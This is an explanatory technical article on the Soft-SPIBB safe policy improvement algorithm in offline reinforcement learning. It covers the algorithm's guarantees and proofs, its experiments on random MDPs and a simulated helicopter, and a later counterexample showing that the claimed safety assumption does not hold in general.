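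An action that leads to a state where the baseline usually makes a bad choice has a low value under the baseline. Once the full algorithm has corrected that later choice, the same action may be the best available, and the algorithm can move probability to it. The resulting policy may be much better than the baseline in the estimated model without being advantageous.

A 1-step version misses such combinations of changes. Even with unlimited data, it would choose the actions that are best if the baseline makes every later decision, and the resulting policy is not generally optimal.

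### Running time

Most of the computation is the same in both versions. Computing the errors takes one pass through the dataset, and evaluating a policy by solving the linear equations takes on the order of |S|³|A|³ operations. The greedy improvement step adds only about |S||A|² operations, because in each state it sorts the actions once and then, for each action, searches all of them for a recipient.

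Nadjahi and colleagues used random test problems with 50 states and four actions. At that size, these formulas give 8 million operations for an evaluation and 800 for a greedy improvement, ignoring constant factors. The exact version instead solves 50 linear programs in the improvement step, each with about three constraints per action.

Nadjahi and colleagues measured the average time to convergence in the grid environment. Exact-Soft-SPIBB's time grew linearly with the number of actions. Approx-Soft-SPIBB was much faster, taking about twice as long as Basic RL and less time than Π_b-SPIBB. Its advantage over Π_b-SPIBB probably comes from the code or the number of iterations, since Π_b-SPIBB's hard-cutoff rule needs only one search per state for the best well-sampled action. The researchers did not time the other competing algorithms because they did not claim to have optimal implementations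 of them.

### Learning without an explicit model

Both versions can also run without computing the estimated model. For each recorded transition from (s, a) to s′ with reward r, the model-free form computes a target,

y = r + γ Σ_a′ π_new(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

where Q is the current estimate and π_new is the policy that the improvement step derives from it. It then fits a new Q to these targets and repeats.

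If Q is a table with one entry per state-action pair, the best fit in squared error is the average target at each pair. The average of the rewards is R̂(s, a), and averaging over the observed next states weights each one by P̂(s′ | s, a). The new entry is therefore

R̂(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P̂(s′ | s, a) Σ_a′ π_new(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

which is the update that the estimated model would give. On this basis, Nadjahi and colleagues state that the model-based and model-free forms are identical when the algorithm has exact counts. Their proof covers one update at a time. The loop described above instead evaluates each policy fully before improving it, so the two forms pass through the same policies only if they also make the same number of updates between improvements.

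The model-free form is slower on a small environment, but it can use a neural network instead of a table, which makes it usable when there are too many states to list. Nadjahi and colleagues tested it this way on a simulated helicopter. In such an environment, the same state hardly ever occurs twice, so exact counts are uninformative and the error function must rely on pseudo-counts, which estimate how much similar data the dataset contains. The algorithm also has to solve the improvement problem at the next state of every transition it trains on. Nadjahi and colleagues considered that the linear program required too much computation for this, so they used only the greedy version.

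## The two guarantees claimed in 2019

In their 2019 paper, presented at the European machine learning conference ECML PKDD, Nadjahi and colleagues state two theorems on how much worse than the baseline a constrained policy can be. Theorem 1 applies only to policies that are also advantageous. Theorem 2 drops that condition but requires an assumption about how estimation error changes from one step to the next. Below, V^π and Q^π are values in the true environment, and V̂^π and Q̂^π are the corresponding values in the estimated model.

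### The difference in value between two policies

Both proofs begin with an identity that splits the difference in value between two policies into one contribution per state:

V^π(s) − V^π_b(s) = Σ_s′ d^π(s′ | s) · Σ_a Q^π_b(s′, a) · (π(a | s′) − π_b(a | s′))

The inner sum is the gain in state s′ from using π for one decision and the baseline afterwards. The weight d^π(s′ | s) is the expected number of visits to s′ when the agent starts in s and follows π, counting a visit after t steps as γ^t. These weights add up over all states to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.95.

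The identity follows from comparing the two policies one decision at a time. Using π for the first decision changes the value by the inner sum at s. From the next state onward, the agent follows π instead of the baseline, so the rest of the difference is γ times the expected value of V^π(s′) − V^π_b(s′). The same argument applies at s′ and every later state, and summing the discounted contributions gives the weights d^π.

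Exchanging the two policies gives a second form, which uses the action values of π and the visits of the baseline:

V^π(s) − V^π_b(s) = Σ_s′ d^π_b(s′ | s) · Σ_a Q^π(s′, a) · (π(a | s′) − π_b(a | s′))

A small example shows that the two forms agree. In state 1, the agent either exits with a reward of 0.5 or enters state 2 with no immediate reward. In state 2, a good action earns 1 and a bad action earns 0, and either one ends the process. The baseline enters with probability 0.5 and then chooses the good action with probability 0.2. A new policy raises these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8. At γ = 0.95, the value of state 1 is 0.345 under the baseline and 0.734 under the new policy, a difference of 0.389.

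| Action values of | Visits of | State 1: gain × visits | State 2: gain × visits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | New policy | −0.124 × 1 | 0.6 × 0.855 | 0.389 |
| New policy | Baseline | 0.104 × 1 | 0.6 × 0.475 | 0.389 |

The gain in state 1 is negative in the first row because entering is worth 0.19 if the baseline chooses the next action, while exiting is worth 0.5. Under the new policy, entering is worth 0.76.

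### Theorem 1: constrained and advantageous policies

Theorem 1 covers any policy π that satisfies the budget with the error function e_Q and is advantageous in the estimated model. With probability at least 1 − δ, in every state s,

V^π(s) − V^π_b(s) ≥ −εV_max / (1 − γ)

This is safe policy improvement with a margin of ζ = εV_max/(1 − γ).

The proof uses the first form of the identity. The true action values of the baseline are unknown, so Nadjahi and colleagues write them as the estimate plus its error:

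Q^π_b = Q̂^π_b + (Q^π_b − Q̂^π_b)

Putting this into the identity gives two sums over states.

The budget limits only the sum with the error. Since e_Q bounds the error of each action value, the earlier argument for a single decision applies, and each visit contributes at most εV_max in absolute value. The visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the sum is at least −εV_max/(1 − γ).

The sum with the estimate cannot be negative, because of the advantageous condition. In each state, its contribution is d^π(s′ | s) times

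Σ_a Q̂^π_b(s′, a) · (π(a | s′) − π_b(a | s′))

A policy is advantageous if this expression is at least zero in every state. The visits are also never negative, so the theorem follows.

The proof does not require knowing how often π visits each state, which is unknown because nobody has run π in the true environment. If the estimated gain were negative in some states and positive in others, the sign of the sum would depend on those visits. In the example, suppose that the estimated model is correct except that entering really leads to state 2 only 20 per cent of the time, and otherwise ends the process with no reward. The new policy then makes 0.171 discounted visits to state 2 instead of 0.855. The sum with the estimate falls from 0.389 to −0.021, and the new policy is worse than the baseline by 0.082.

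The proof also requires an error bound only for the baseline's action values. The baseline is fixed before the data are collected, whereas the trained policy depends on the data, and training tends to select policies whose estimated values are too high. A bound for one fixed policy, such as e_Q, therefore does not apply to the trained policy. Even for the baseline, the 2019 proof of e_Q has the gap described earlier. Scholl and colleagues later proved a corrected theorem that uses Monte Carlo estimates instead.

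### Why only the 1-step versions were meant to qualify

The new policy in the example is better than the baseline in both states, but it is not advantageous, because its gain in state 1 is −0.124 under the baseline's action values. Nadjahi and colleagues note that an advantageous policy always improves on the baseline in the process where the condition holds, as the identity shows, but that a policy can improve on the baseline without being advantageous.

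The full algorithms can produce this kind of policy from their second improvement step onward. If the first step raises the probability of the good action to 0.8, entering is then worth 0.76, and the second step moves probability toward entering.

The 1-step versions stop before this can happen, so Nadjahi and colleagues held that Theorem 1 covers those that use e_Q. They considered the advantageous condition too conservative for general use, but reported that they could not prove a more general bound for policies constrained under e_Q.

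### Assumption 1: how fast the error may grow

Theorem 2 replaces e_Q with e_P, the bound on transition error, which does not depend on any policy. It also requires Assumption 1, that there is a constant κ < 1/γ such that, for every state-action pair (s, a),

Σ_s′,a′ e_P(s′, a′) · π_b(a′ | s′) · P*(s′ | s, a) ≤ κ · e_P(s, a)

The left-hand side is the expected error at the next pair if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the baseline. The assumption limits this to κ times the error at the current pair.

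The range for κ is narrow. The expected error at the next pair cannot be below the smallest error of any pair, so κ must be at least 1 unless the process can end at the pair with that smallest error. At γ = 0.95, κ must also be below 1.053, so the expected error may grow by at most about 5 per cent in one step from any pair in the environment. The error e_P shrinks as one over the square root of the count, so when all possible next pairs have the same count, that count must be more than about 90 per cent of the count at the current pair.

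The constant in e_P cancels from both sides, so changing δ does not affect whether the assumption holds. Whether it holds depends on the distribution of counts in the dataset, the baseline, and the true transition probabilities. A user does not know those probabilities and so cannot check the assumption exactly.

Scholl found no justification or interpretation of the assumption in the 2019 paper. The interpretation as an expected next error is his own, and he remarked that some relation between the counts of successive pairs is plausible. He and his colleagues later proved that the assumption does not hold in general.

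### Where the proof uses the assumption

The budget multiplies each change in probability by the error at that state-action pair alone, but the pair's value also depends on everything that happens afterwards. An action with thousands of observations may lead to a state with only a few, which makes its estimated value much less reliable than its own count suggests. Changing that action's probability would still use little of the budget. Assumption 1 excludes this case by limiting later errors relative to the error at the current pair.

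Nadjahi and colleagues make the connection in a lemma. Under Assumption 1, any policy π constrained under e_P satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|Q^π(s, a) − Q̂^π(s, a)| ≤ ( e_P(s, a) + γε/(1 − γ) ) · V_max / (1 − κγ)

at every pair. This is a bound for the trained policy itself.

The proof computes Q^π and Q̂^π side by side by repeated updates, starting both from zero. The bound holds at the start because their difference is zero. Suppose it holds after some number of updates. The next update adds two kinds of error at (s, a).

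1. The reward and the transition probabilities at the pair itself may be wrong. Together they contribute at most e_P(s, a) · (R_max + γV_max), which equals e_P(s, a) · V_max if V_max = R_max/(1 − γ). The 2019 paper also allows a smaller V_max, but this step of the proof does not.
2. The difference that already exists at the next pair carries over, multiplied by γ. By the bound for the previous update, it depends on the error e_P at the next pair.

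The agent chooses the next action with π, whereas Assumption 1 concerns the baseline. The proof therefore writes π as π_b plus the change from π_b. By the budget, the change adds at most ε to the expected error at the next pair. By Assumption 1, the baseline's part is at most κ · e_P(s, a). In units of V_max, the total is

e_P(s, a) + γ/(1 − κγ) · ( κ · e_P(s, a) + ε + γε/(1 − γ) )

which simplifies to the bound in the lemma. The bound thus survives every update, and the updates converge to Q^π and Q̂^π.

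The factor 1/(1 − κγ) comes from adding up the errors along a trajectory. An error of e_P at the current pair can be followed by κe_P after one step, κ²e_P after two, and so on. With discounting, the sum is e_P · (1 + κγ + (κγ)² + …), which is finite only if κγ < 1, so the assumption requires κ < 1/γ. At γ = 0.95 and κ = 1, the lemma allows an error of (20e_P + 380ε) · V_max in an action value.

### Theorem 2: constrained policies in general

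Under Assumption 1, any policy constrained under e_P satisfies the following in every state s, with probability at least 1 − δ:

V^π(s) − V^π_b(s) ≥ V̂^π(s) − V̂^π_b(s) − 2 · ‖d^π_b(· | s) − d̂^π_b(· | s)‖₁ · V_max − (1 + γ) / ((1 − γ)²(1 − κγ)) · εV_max

The double bars stand for the sum of absolute differences over all states, and d̂^π_b is the baseline's visit count in the estimated model. Scholl and colleagues number the theorems differently in their 2022 paper, where they discuss this result as "Theorem 1".

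The proof starts from the second form of the identity, which uses the action values of π and the visits of the baseline. It replaces both with their counterparts in the estimated model. The identity also holds in that model, so the result is exactly the estimated gain, V̂^π(s) − V̂^π_b(s). The other two terms of the theorem bound the error from these replacements.

The theorem's state-visit term comes from replacing the visits. In each state, the average Q̂^π under the two policies differs by at most 2V_max, because the absolute changes in probability add up to at most 2. Multiplying this bound by the error in the visits gives the term.

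Replacing the action values gives the last term. The lemma bounds the error in Q^π, and each error counts in proportion to the change in probability at its pair. For one visit to a state, this gives at most

( ε + 2γε/(1 − γ) ) · V_max / (1 − κγ) = (1 + γ) / ((1 − γ)(1 − κγ)) · εV_max

The first ε is the budget, and the 2 is again the largest possible total change in probability. Multiplying by the baseline's 1/(1 − γ) discounted visits completes the proof. The printed proof has one inequality reversed at an intermediate step, but the result follows once it is corrected.

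Using the first form of the identity would have avoided Assumption 1, because the proof would then need only the baseline's action values and e_Q. However, the state-visit term would concern the visits of π, and the dataset contains trajectories of the baseline. Nadjahi and colleagues could at least hope to estimate the baseline's visits from its own data. They give the bound

‖d^π_b(· | s) − d̂^π_b(· | s)‖₁ ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · √( (2 / N(s)) · log( 2^|S| / δ ) )

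where N(s) is the number of recorded transitions from state s. The proof again relies on the 2003 theorem by Weissman and co-authors, which concerns distributions estimated from independent observations. The visits d̂^π_b come from the estimated model instead, so this proof has the same kind of gap as the one for e_Q.

Even if this bound holds, the state-visit term is large. In the 25-state grid, with γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, it is about 255V_max/√N(s). No policy can be worse than another by more than 2V_max, and the term falls below that only after about 16,000 visits to s.

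The state-visit term also does not shrink with the budget. At ε = 0, the new policy is identical to the baseline, so it cannot perform worse, yet the theorem still allows a loss as large as this term. The proof would avoid this if it kept the actual change in probability instead of replacing it with its maximum of 2.

Scholl's thesis and the 2022 paper both quote the term as +2 · ‖d^π(· | s) − d^π_b(· | s)‖₁ · V_max, which compares the visits of two policies in the true environment and is added to the bound instead of subtracted. The 2019 proof supports only the form given earlier.

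### The cost of a longer horizon

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is often called the horizon, because it indicates roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. The loss that Theorem 1 allows is proportional to it. The last term of Theorem 2 grows roughly as its cube if κ = 1:

| γ | Horizon | Loss allowed by Theorem 1 | Last term of Theorem 2, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10εV_max | 1,900εV_max |
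| 0.95 | 20 | 20εV_max | 15,600εV_max |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100εV_max | 1,990,000εV_max |

At γ = 0.95, the last term of Theorem 2 is 780 times the loss allowed by Theorem 1 for the same ε. The same policy also uses more of the budget under e_P than under e_Q. In the 25-state grid it uses about 1.76 times as much, which raises the ratio to nearly 1,400. The last term also grows with κ, reaching 312,000εV_max at κ = 1.05, close to the limit of 1.053.

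Most of this comes from the assumption that the policy may change completely in every state. At γ = 0.95 and κ = 1, the proof allows 780εV_max per visit, of which 760εV_max comes from the maximum total change of 2. If the policy moved at most 0.1 of probability mass in each state, the total change would be at most 0.2, and the same argument would give 96εV_max per visit, or 1,920εV_max overall.

Theorem 2 has the advantage of counting the estimated gain, so it could in principle show that the new policy is better than the baseline, while Theorem 1 can only limit the loss. However, the estimated gain cannot exceed 2V_max. At γ = 0.95 and κ = 1, it could therefore outweigh the last term only if ε were below about 0.00013, even if the state-visit term were zero.

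Nadjahi and colleagues acknowledge the cubic dependence and describe it as weaker than the bounds for SPIBB. Scholl and colleagues quote the guarantee for Π_b-SPIBB as

V^π(s) − V^π_b(s) ≥ −(4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2 / N∧) · log( 2|S||A| · 2^|S| / δ ) )

The square root equals e_P for a pair that occurs N∧ times, so at γ = 0.95 the allowed loss is 80 times that error, in units of V_max. The two bounds can be compared directly when every pair occurs at least N∧ times. Π_b-SPIBB then corresponds to a budget with the same error, ε/2, for every pair, and Assumption 1 holds with κ = 1. For the same policy, the last term of Theorem 2 is 31,200 times the error, or 390 times the loss in the SPIBB bound.

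Nadjahi and colleagues defend the weaker bound by arguing that it allows a safe search over more policies when the error function is tighter. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) likewise calls the bound looser than SPIBB's but the policy search less constrained. Neither paper derives a better guarantee from the larger set of policies, and their evidence that Soft-SPIBB makes good use of that set is experimental.

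## The 2019 experiments on random MDPs and a simulated helicopter

In 2019, Nadjahi and colleagues tested Soft-SPIBB on two kinds of task. The first is a large collection of small, randomly generated Markov decision processes (MDPs), where an algorithm can count exactly how often each state-action pair occurs. The second is a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and velocities, where a neural network replaces the table of action values. Laroche and colleagues had built both tasks to test SPIBB. Nadjahi and colleagues made a few changes, some of which affect how to interpret the results.

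### The random environments and their baselines

Each random environment has 50 states and four actions, and each action in a given state can lead to only four next states. The only reward is 1 for entering a goal state, which ends the trajectory. The generator picks the possible goal with the lowest optimal value, which is roughly the state hardest to reach. At γ = 0.95, the optimal policy is worth about 0.6 on average, the same as a reward of 1 received after ten steps.

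The quality of the baseline depends on a parameter η, which takes nine values from 0.1 to 0.9:

ρ(π_b, M) = η · ρ(π*, M) + (1 − η) · ρ(π̃, M)

π* is the optimal policy and π̃ chooses actions uniformly at random, so a baseline with η = 0.9 performs 90 per cent of the way from random to optimal. To build a baseline, the generator first uses the optimal action values to make a policy that favours better actions but sometimes chooses the others, and whose performance is halfway between the target and the optimum. It then repeatedly picks a random state and moves 0.1 of probability from the best action to another one, until performance falls to the target. These changes give the baseline arbitrary mistakes that a learning algorithm can correct.

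Nadjahi and colleagues then added a second goal, also with a reward of 1, in a uniformly chosen state. The new goal is easier to reach because the original is the hardest. The baseline aims at the original goal and reaches the new one only by chance. They made this change to show that Soft-SPIBB is less conservative than SPIBB but still safe, so the benchmark favors larger departures from the baseline by design. Because η describes the baseline's quality before the change, a baseline with η = 0.9 may be much further from optimal once the easier goal is available.

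In the modified environment, the baseline collects datasets of 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 trajectories, and every algorithm trains on each of them. Nadjahi and colleagues repeated the whole procedure about 100,000 times, with a new environment each time. The shared datasets ensure that no algorithm gets better results because it was tested on easier environments.

Environments differ in how much a policy can earn, so the score is relative to the baseline and the optimum:

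( ρ(π, M*) − ρ(π_b, M*) ) / ( ρ(π*, M*) − ρ(π_b, M*) )

A score of 0 means that the new policy performs as well as the baseline, and 1 means that it is optimal. The same loss gives a more negative score when the baseline is strong, because the denominator is smaller. Without the second goal, a score of −0.5 means a loss of 5 per cent of the distance between random and optimal performance at η = 0.9, and 45 per cent at η = 0.1. Laroche and colleagues therefore describe −0.5 against a strong baseline as still a good performance, although the new policy is worse than the baseline.

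### Competing algorithms and their settings

Besides Basic RL, RaMDP and the two versions of SPIBB, the comparison includes two older methods. High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI) trains a policy on part of the data, mixes it with the baseline in various proportions, and uses the rest to choose the mixture with the highest lower bound on performance. The Robust MDP method chooses the policy that does best in the worst environment compatible with the data. Both performed poorly, and Nadjahi and colleagues did not discuss them further.

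Nadjahi and colleagues tuned a setting beforehand for every method except Basic RL. For RaMDP, this setting is κ in the reward penalty κ/√N(s, a). Laroche and colleagues calculated that the theory behind RaMDP requires a κ of about 100 in these small environments, but found that 0.003 worked best. The theory also includes a safety test, which every RaMDP policy failed, so they reported RaMDP's results without the test.

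Nadjahi and colleagues set SPIBB's hard cutoff N∧ to 10. A higher cutoff made SPIBB safer but lowered its average score, and a lower one did the opposite. They chose 10 because it seemed the best compromise and because Soft-SPIBB beat SPIBB on both measures at that value. The tuning results they show for SPIBB come from environments without the second goal. Their comparison therefore shows that Soft-SPIBB beat SPIBB at one reasonable cutoff, but SPIBB might have matched Soft-SPIBB's average score with a lower cutoff or its safety with a higher one.

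### Results on the random MDPs

The main comparison uses the strongest baseline, η = 0.9, and sets ε = 2 for Soft-SPIBB. Nadjahi and colleagues present the results as curves and coloured maps rather than numbers. Basic RL and RaMDP had the highest mean scores, but their 1%-CVaR was below the baseline. Approx-Soft-SPIBB, the greedy version, beat both Π_b-SPIBB and Π_≤b-SPIBB on the mean and on the 1%-CVaR.

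The second goal probably explains why Basic RL did so well on average. When Laroche and colleagues ran the benchmark without it, also at η = 0.9 and with N∧ = 10, Π_≤b-SPIBB had the highest mean, followed by RaMDP, Π_b-SPIBB and Basic RL. An easy goal that the baseline ignores makes large policy changes more rewarding, which helps Basic RL and may also account for part of Soft-SPIBB's lead over SPIBB. Nadjahi and colleagues did not report a comparison of Soft-SPIBB and SPIBB on the original random MDPs.

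Exact-Soft-SPIBB had a slightly higher mean than the greedy version but was slightly less safe. Nadjahi and colleagues concluded that it did not justify the extra computation.

The 1-step version of Approx-Soft-SPIBB was no safer than the full version, although it was the one meant to qualify for the stronger guarantee. It also performed worse than the full version on larger datasets, as one would expect from a single improvement step.

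Nadjahi and colleagues also averaged performance over the worst 0.1 per cent of runs, about 100 out of 100,000, for every baseline strength and dataset size. RaMDP was unsafe with strong baselines and with small datasets. Approx-Soft-SPIBB at ε = 2 was slightly unsafe only at η = 0.9 with datasets of 10 trajectories. In all other settings, its average was at or above the baseline's performance.

With a weak baseline (η = 0.1) in the version without the second goal, Laroche and colleagues found that Basic RL and RaMDP performed best on average and were also the safest, while SPIBB was too conservative on small datasets. The case for methods like SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB is therefore strongest when the existing policy is already good.

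### How much the choice of ε matters

With the strongest baseline, the best value of ε was between 0.5 and 2, depending on how much average performance the user would give up for safety. Results changed gradually across this range. Raising ε from 0.5 to 2 relaxes the constraint as much as having 16 times as many observations of every state-action pair.

RaMDP was much harder to tune. Once κ reached 0.0035, the penalties outweighed the reward and the policy no longer headed for the goal. In the earlier grid experiment, Laroche and colleagues found that RaMDP behaved almost like Basic RL when κ was 0.002 or below. That leaves only a narrow range in which the penalty is useful.

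These results show how the algorithms behave with tuned settings on environments from one generator. They could not establish a guarantee even if Scholl and colleagues had not later found that the claimed one does not hold in general. The safety condition has to hold in each environment separately, but the benchmark pools runs from many. If an algorithm failed on every dataset in one environment out of 10,000, those failures would make up a tenth of the worst 0.1 per cent of runs, and good results in the other nine tenths could hide them.

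The tuned ε is also far too large for the 2019 theorems to be informative. At ε = 2 and γ = 0.95, Theorem 1 allows a loss of 40V_max, which is 20 times the largest possible loss. Scholl and colleagues later repeated the random-MDP comparison and added a second benchmark.

### The helicopter task

The helicopter moves in a square with sides of length 1. Its state consists of two coordinates and two velocities. It starts at a random position in the lower-left ninth of the square, with a random velocity, and should leave the square as close as possible to the upper-right corner. At each step, the agent chooses backward, zero or forward thrust in each of the two dimensions, which gives nine actions.

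A step lasts 0.1 units of time, so full thrust changes the velocity by 0.1. The simulator also adds random noise to the velocity with a standard deviation of 0.05, half the effect of full thrust, and a smaller amount to the position. If either velocity exceeds 1 in absolute value, the motor melts and the episode ends with a reward of −1. If the helicopter leaves the square at a distance d from the target corner, the reward is

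min( 10, max( −1, 1/d − 4 ) )

The helicopter receives −1 if it exits more than a third of a side length from the corner, the same as if it melts the motor. The reward is positive for distances below 0.25 and reaches its maximum of 10 at about 0.07.

For the baseline, Nadjahi and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates action values, while it interacted with the simulator. They then converted its estimates into a policy that chooses actions with higher estimated values more often. The offline algorithms used the same kind of network but learned only from the baseline's recorded transitions.

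### Counting similar states

To compute the pseudo-counts that stand in for exact counts here, Nadjahi and colleagues gave each recorded transition a weight that depends on its distance from the state in question:

Ñ(s, a) = Σ_j max( 0, 1 − 5 · d(s, s_j) )

The sum includes only transitions in which the baseline took action a, and d is the Euclidean distance between two states, including their velocities. A transition from the same state counts as 1, one from a state 0.1 away counts as 0.5, and one from a state 0.2 or more away counts as 0. The error function is then 1/√Ñ(s, a), without the constants in the earlier error bounds.

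These counts are low even in the largest dataset. If 10,000 transitions were spread evenly over all state-action pairs, a typical pair away from the edges would have a pseudo-count of only about 0.4. The baseline's data are concentrated along its usual routes, so the algorithms have reasonable evidence there and very little elsewhere.

The distance formula is a heuristic for this task. It gives a difference of 0.1 in position the same weight as 0.1 in velocity. Nadjahi and colleagues left more general pseudo-count methods to future work. Laroche and colleagues had used a weight of 1 − d, which counts transitions up to five times as far away. They could not get RaMDP to work with it at 10,000 transitions, whereas Nadjahi and colleagues got a fairly good average with the narrower weight. The choice of weight may explain the difference, although other details of the implementation also changed.

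Pseudo-counts also make the method slower to train and use. Computing them took about 20 minutes for 10,000 transitions, and the time grows with the square of the dataset's size. The trained policy still needs the dataset when it runs, because it must compute a pseudo-count for every new state it reaches. The neural-network version of Soft-SPIBB took about 50 per cent longer to run than the neural-network version of SPIBB.

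### Results on the helicopter

For each dataset size, Nadjahi and colleagues generated 20 datasets and trained every algorithm 15 times on each, giving 300 runs per setting. They repeated the training because a DQN can produce very different policies from the same data, depending on its random starting weights and the order of the transitions during training. Because they had only 300 runs, they reported the 10%-CVaR, which is the average performance of the worst 30 runs.

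Each cell gives the mean reward followed by the 10%-CVaR, using the best setting found for each algorithm:

| Policy | 1,000 transitions | 3,000 transitions | 6,000 transitions | 10,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx-Soft-SPIBB | 2.72 / 1.88 | 3.23 / 2.38 | 3.39 / 2.54 | 3.61 / 2.69 |
| Π_b-SPIBB | 2.74 / 1.91 | 3.19 / 2.37 | 3.30 / 2.41 | 3.39 / 2.46 |
| RaMDP | not reported | 0.85 / −0.70 | not reported | 3.21 / 1.65 |
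| DQN | −0.91 / −1.00 | −0.72 / −1.00 | 0.07 / −1.00 | 0.22 / −1.00 |
| Baseline | 2.30 / 1.59 | 2.30 / 1.59 | 2.30 / 1.59 | 2.30 / 1.59 |

The baseline is a single fixed policy, yet its 10%-CVaR is 0.71 below its mean. Laroche and colleagues attribute this gap to evaluation error. Each test covers a limited number of simulated flights, so the same policy scores higher in some tests than in others. The trained policies' scores contain the same kind of error. Much of the 0.92 gap for Approx-Soft-SPIBB at 10,000 transitions may therefore come from testing rather than from bad policies.

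Plain DQN, the counterpart of Basic RL, was far worse than the baseline at every dataset size, and its 10%-CVaR was always the lowest possible reward. RaMDP improved on the baseline's mean by 0.91 at 10,000 transitions, but its 10%-CVaR was only slightly higher than the baseline's. At 3,000 transitions, it was much worse than the baseline on both measures.

SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB improved on the baseline at every dataset size. Soft-SPIBB's scores were slightly lower than SPIBB's at 1,000 transitions, but it overtook SPIBB as the dataset grew. At 10,000 transitions, its mean was higher by 0.22 and its 10%-CVaR by 0.23. With 6,000 transitions, it matched the mean that SPIBB reached with 10,000.

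Nadjahi and colleagues showed no error bars, saying that the number of runs made them too thin to see. This is more convincing for 100,000 runs than for 300. If the helicopter scores are roughly normally distributed, the gaps between mean and CVaR imply a standard deviation of about 0.5, and the difference between two averages of 300 independent runs would have a standard error of about 0.04. By that estimate, the lead of 0.22 at 10,000 transitions is clear, but the differences at 1,000 and 3,000 are too small to separate the two algorithms. The true uncertainty may be larger because the 300 runs share only 20 datasets, so two misleading datasets could account for all of the worst 30 runs.

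The table also shows each algorithm at its best setting, which Nadjahi and colleagues could find only by testing the trained policies in the simulator. Someone with only a dataset would have to choose ε or N∧ without such tests. Soft-SPIBB has some advantage here because its performance depended less on ε than SPIBB's did on N∧ and was more stable across dataset sizes.

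## 2021–2022: why the claimed guarantee does not hold

Scholl found a fault behind each of the two 2019 theorems and described both in his April 2021 master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich. The proof of Theorem 1 applies Hoeffding's inequality to a quantity that the inequality does not cover, and Theorem 2 depends on Assumption 1, which does not hold in general. Scholl then published the results with his three advisers, Felix Dietrich of the same university and Clemens Otte and Steffen Udluft of Siemens. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) gives a shorter proof that Assumption 1 fails, and their longer paper of the same year repeats that proof. Scholl and colleagues point to two earlier works that repeat the claim that Soft-SPIBB is provably safe, *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline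 Policy* and a 2020 thesis by Leurent on autonomous driving.

### Pairs missing from the dataset

Assumption 1 requires that, at every state-action pair, the expected error at the next pair is at most κ times the current error, with κ below 1/γ.

The simplest failure Scholl describes occurs when a state-action pair is in the dataset but one of its possible next pairs is not. The missing pair has a count of zero, so its error is infinite. The expected next error is then also infinite, however unlikely the missing pair is. The error at the current pair is finite, so no κ can satisfy the inequality. Scholl notes that this happened almost every time in his experiments unless the dataset was large enough to cover every pair.

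Scholl considers two replies. One is to collect data until every possible pair has occurred. The other is to give missing pairs an error of 2 instead of infinity, since two probability distributions can never differ by more than 2 in total. The 2019 theorems allow this because they hold for any error function that is a valid bound. He therefore looks for a counterexample that neither reply rules out.

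### The counterexample

The environment has a state 0 with a single action, which leads to each of n other states with probability 1/n. These states have at most one action, so only one policy is possible. Let N be the number of visits to state 0 in the dataset and N₁, …, N_n the numbers of visits to the other states, where each N_i is at least 1. Every visit to state 0 leads to exactly one of these states, so the N_i add up to N.

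Since e_P shrinks as one over the square root of the count and its constant cancels, the ratio of the expected next error to the current error is

√N · (1/n) Σ_i 1/√N_i

The claim is that this ratio is at least √n for every possible dataset. Scholl's thesis proves it with calculus, by showing that an equal split of the visits minimises the sum. The 2022 papers use Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, and the reverse for a concave function. They apply it first to 1/x, which is convex, and then to √x, which is concave:

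(1/n) Σ_i 1/√N_i ≥ 1 / ( (1/n) Σ_i √N_i ) ≥ 1 / √( (1/n) Σ_i N_i ) = √n / √N

Multiplying by √N gives the result. Assumption 1 therefore fails whenever √n is greater than 1/γ. Two successors are enough if γ is above 1/√2 (about 0.707). Lower discount factors require more successors, for example five at γ = 0.5.

With 100 visits to state 0 and 50 to each of two successors, the ratio is √(100/50) = 1.41, well above the limit of 1.053 at γ = 0.95. An uneven split raises the ratio further, to 1.44 with 60 and 40 visits and to 2.11 with 90 and 10.

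Scholl proved that for every γ there is an environment in which every dataset violates the assumption, whatever the value of δ. One environment, one dataset and one choice of γ and δ would have been enough to refute the assumption, but Scholl wanted to show that choosing the parameters well could not make it hold in general. Because every dataset in such an environment violates the assumption, it would not help to assume only that the inequality holds with high probability.

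The n successors in the printed example are terminal states, where there is no action to take and so no transition or reward to estimate. If terminal states counted as having no error, the expected next error would be zero and the assumption would hold. Scholl answers this objection by giving each successor one action that leads back to state 0. In a long run with 100 visits to state 0, the successors still share those 100 visits, and the ratio at state 0 is still at least 1.41. If the record stops just as the agent reaches a successor, that successor has one fewer observation and the ratio is slightly higher.

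Scholl sets the error to 2 only for pairs that never occur. Capping every error at 2 would be more consistent, and it would satisfy Assumption 1 on very small datasets because all errors would be equal. In the example with two successors and δ = 0.05, e_P is about 3.7/√N, so the cap sets all errors to 2 during the first three visits to state 0. From the fourth visit on, the error at state 0 is below 2 and the assumption fails at γ = 0.95. The cap therefore helps only while the errors contain no information about which pairs have more data, which Soft-SPIBB is meant to use.

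### How little branching is enough

The counterexample has equally likely successors, but the same calculation works for any probabilities. Suppose that the next pairs occur only after the current one, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, and that their counts are in proportion, N_j = p_j · N. The ratio is then

Σ_j p_j · √N / √(p_j N) = Σ_j √p_j

This sum equals 1 if only one next pair is possible and exceeds 1 otherwise, because the square root of a number between 0 and 1 is larger than the number.

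| Probabilities of the next pairs | Expected next error / current error | Assumption 1 requires γ below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 1.03 | 0.970 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.09 | 0.913 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.26 | 0.791 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.707 |
| four at 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |

At γ = 0.95, a second branch with a probability of only 0.3 per cent is enough to violate the assumption.

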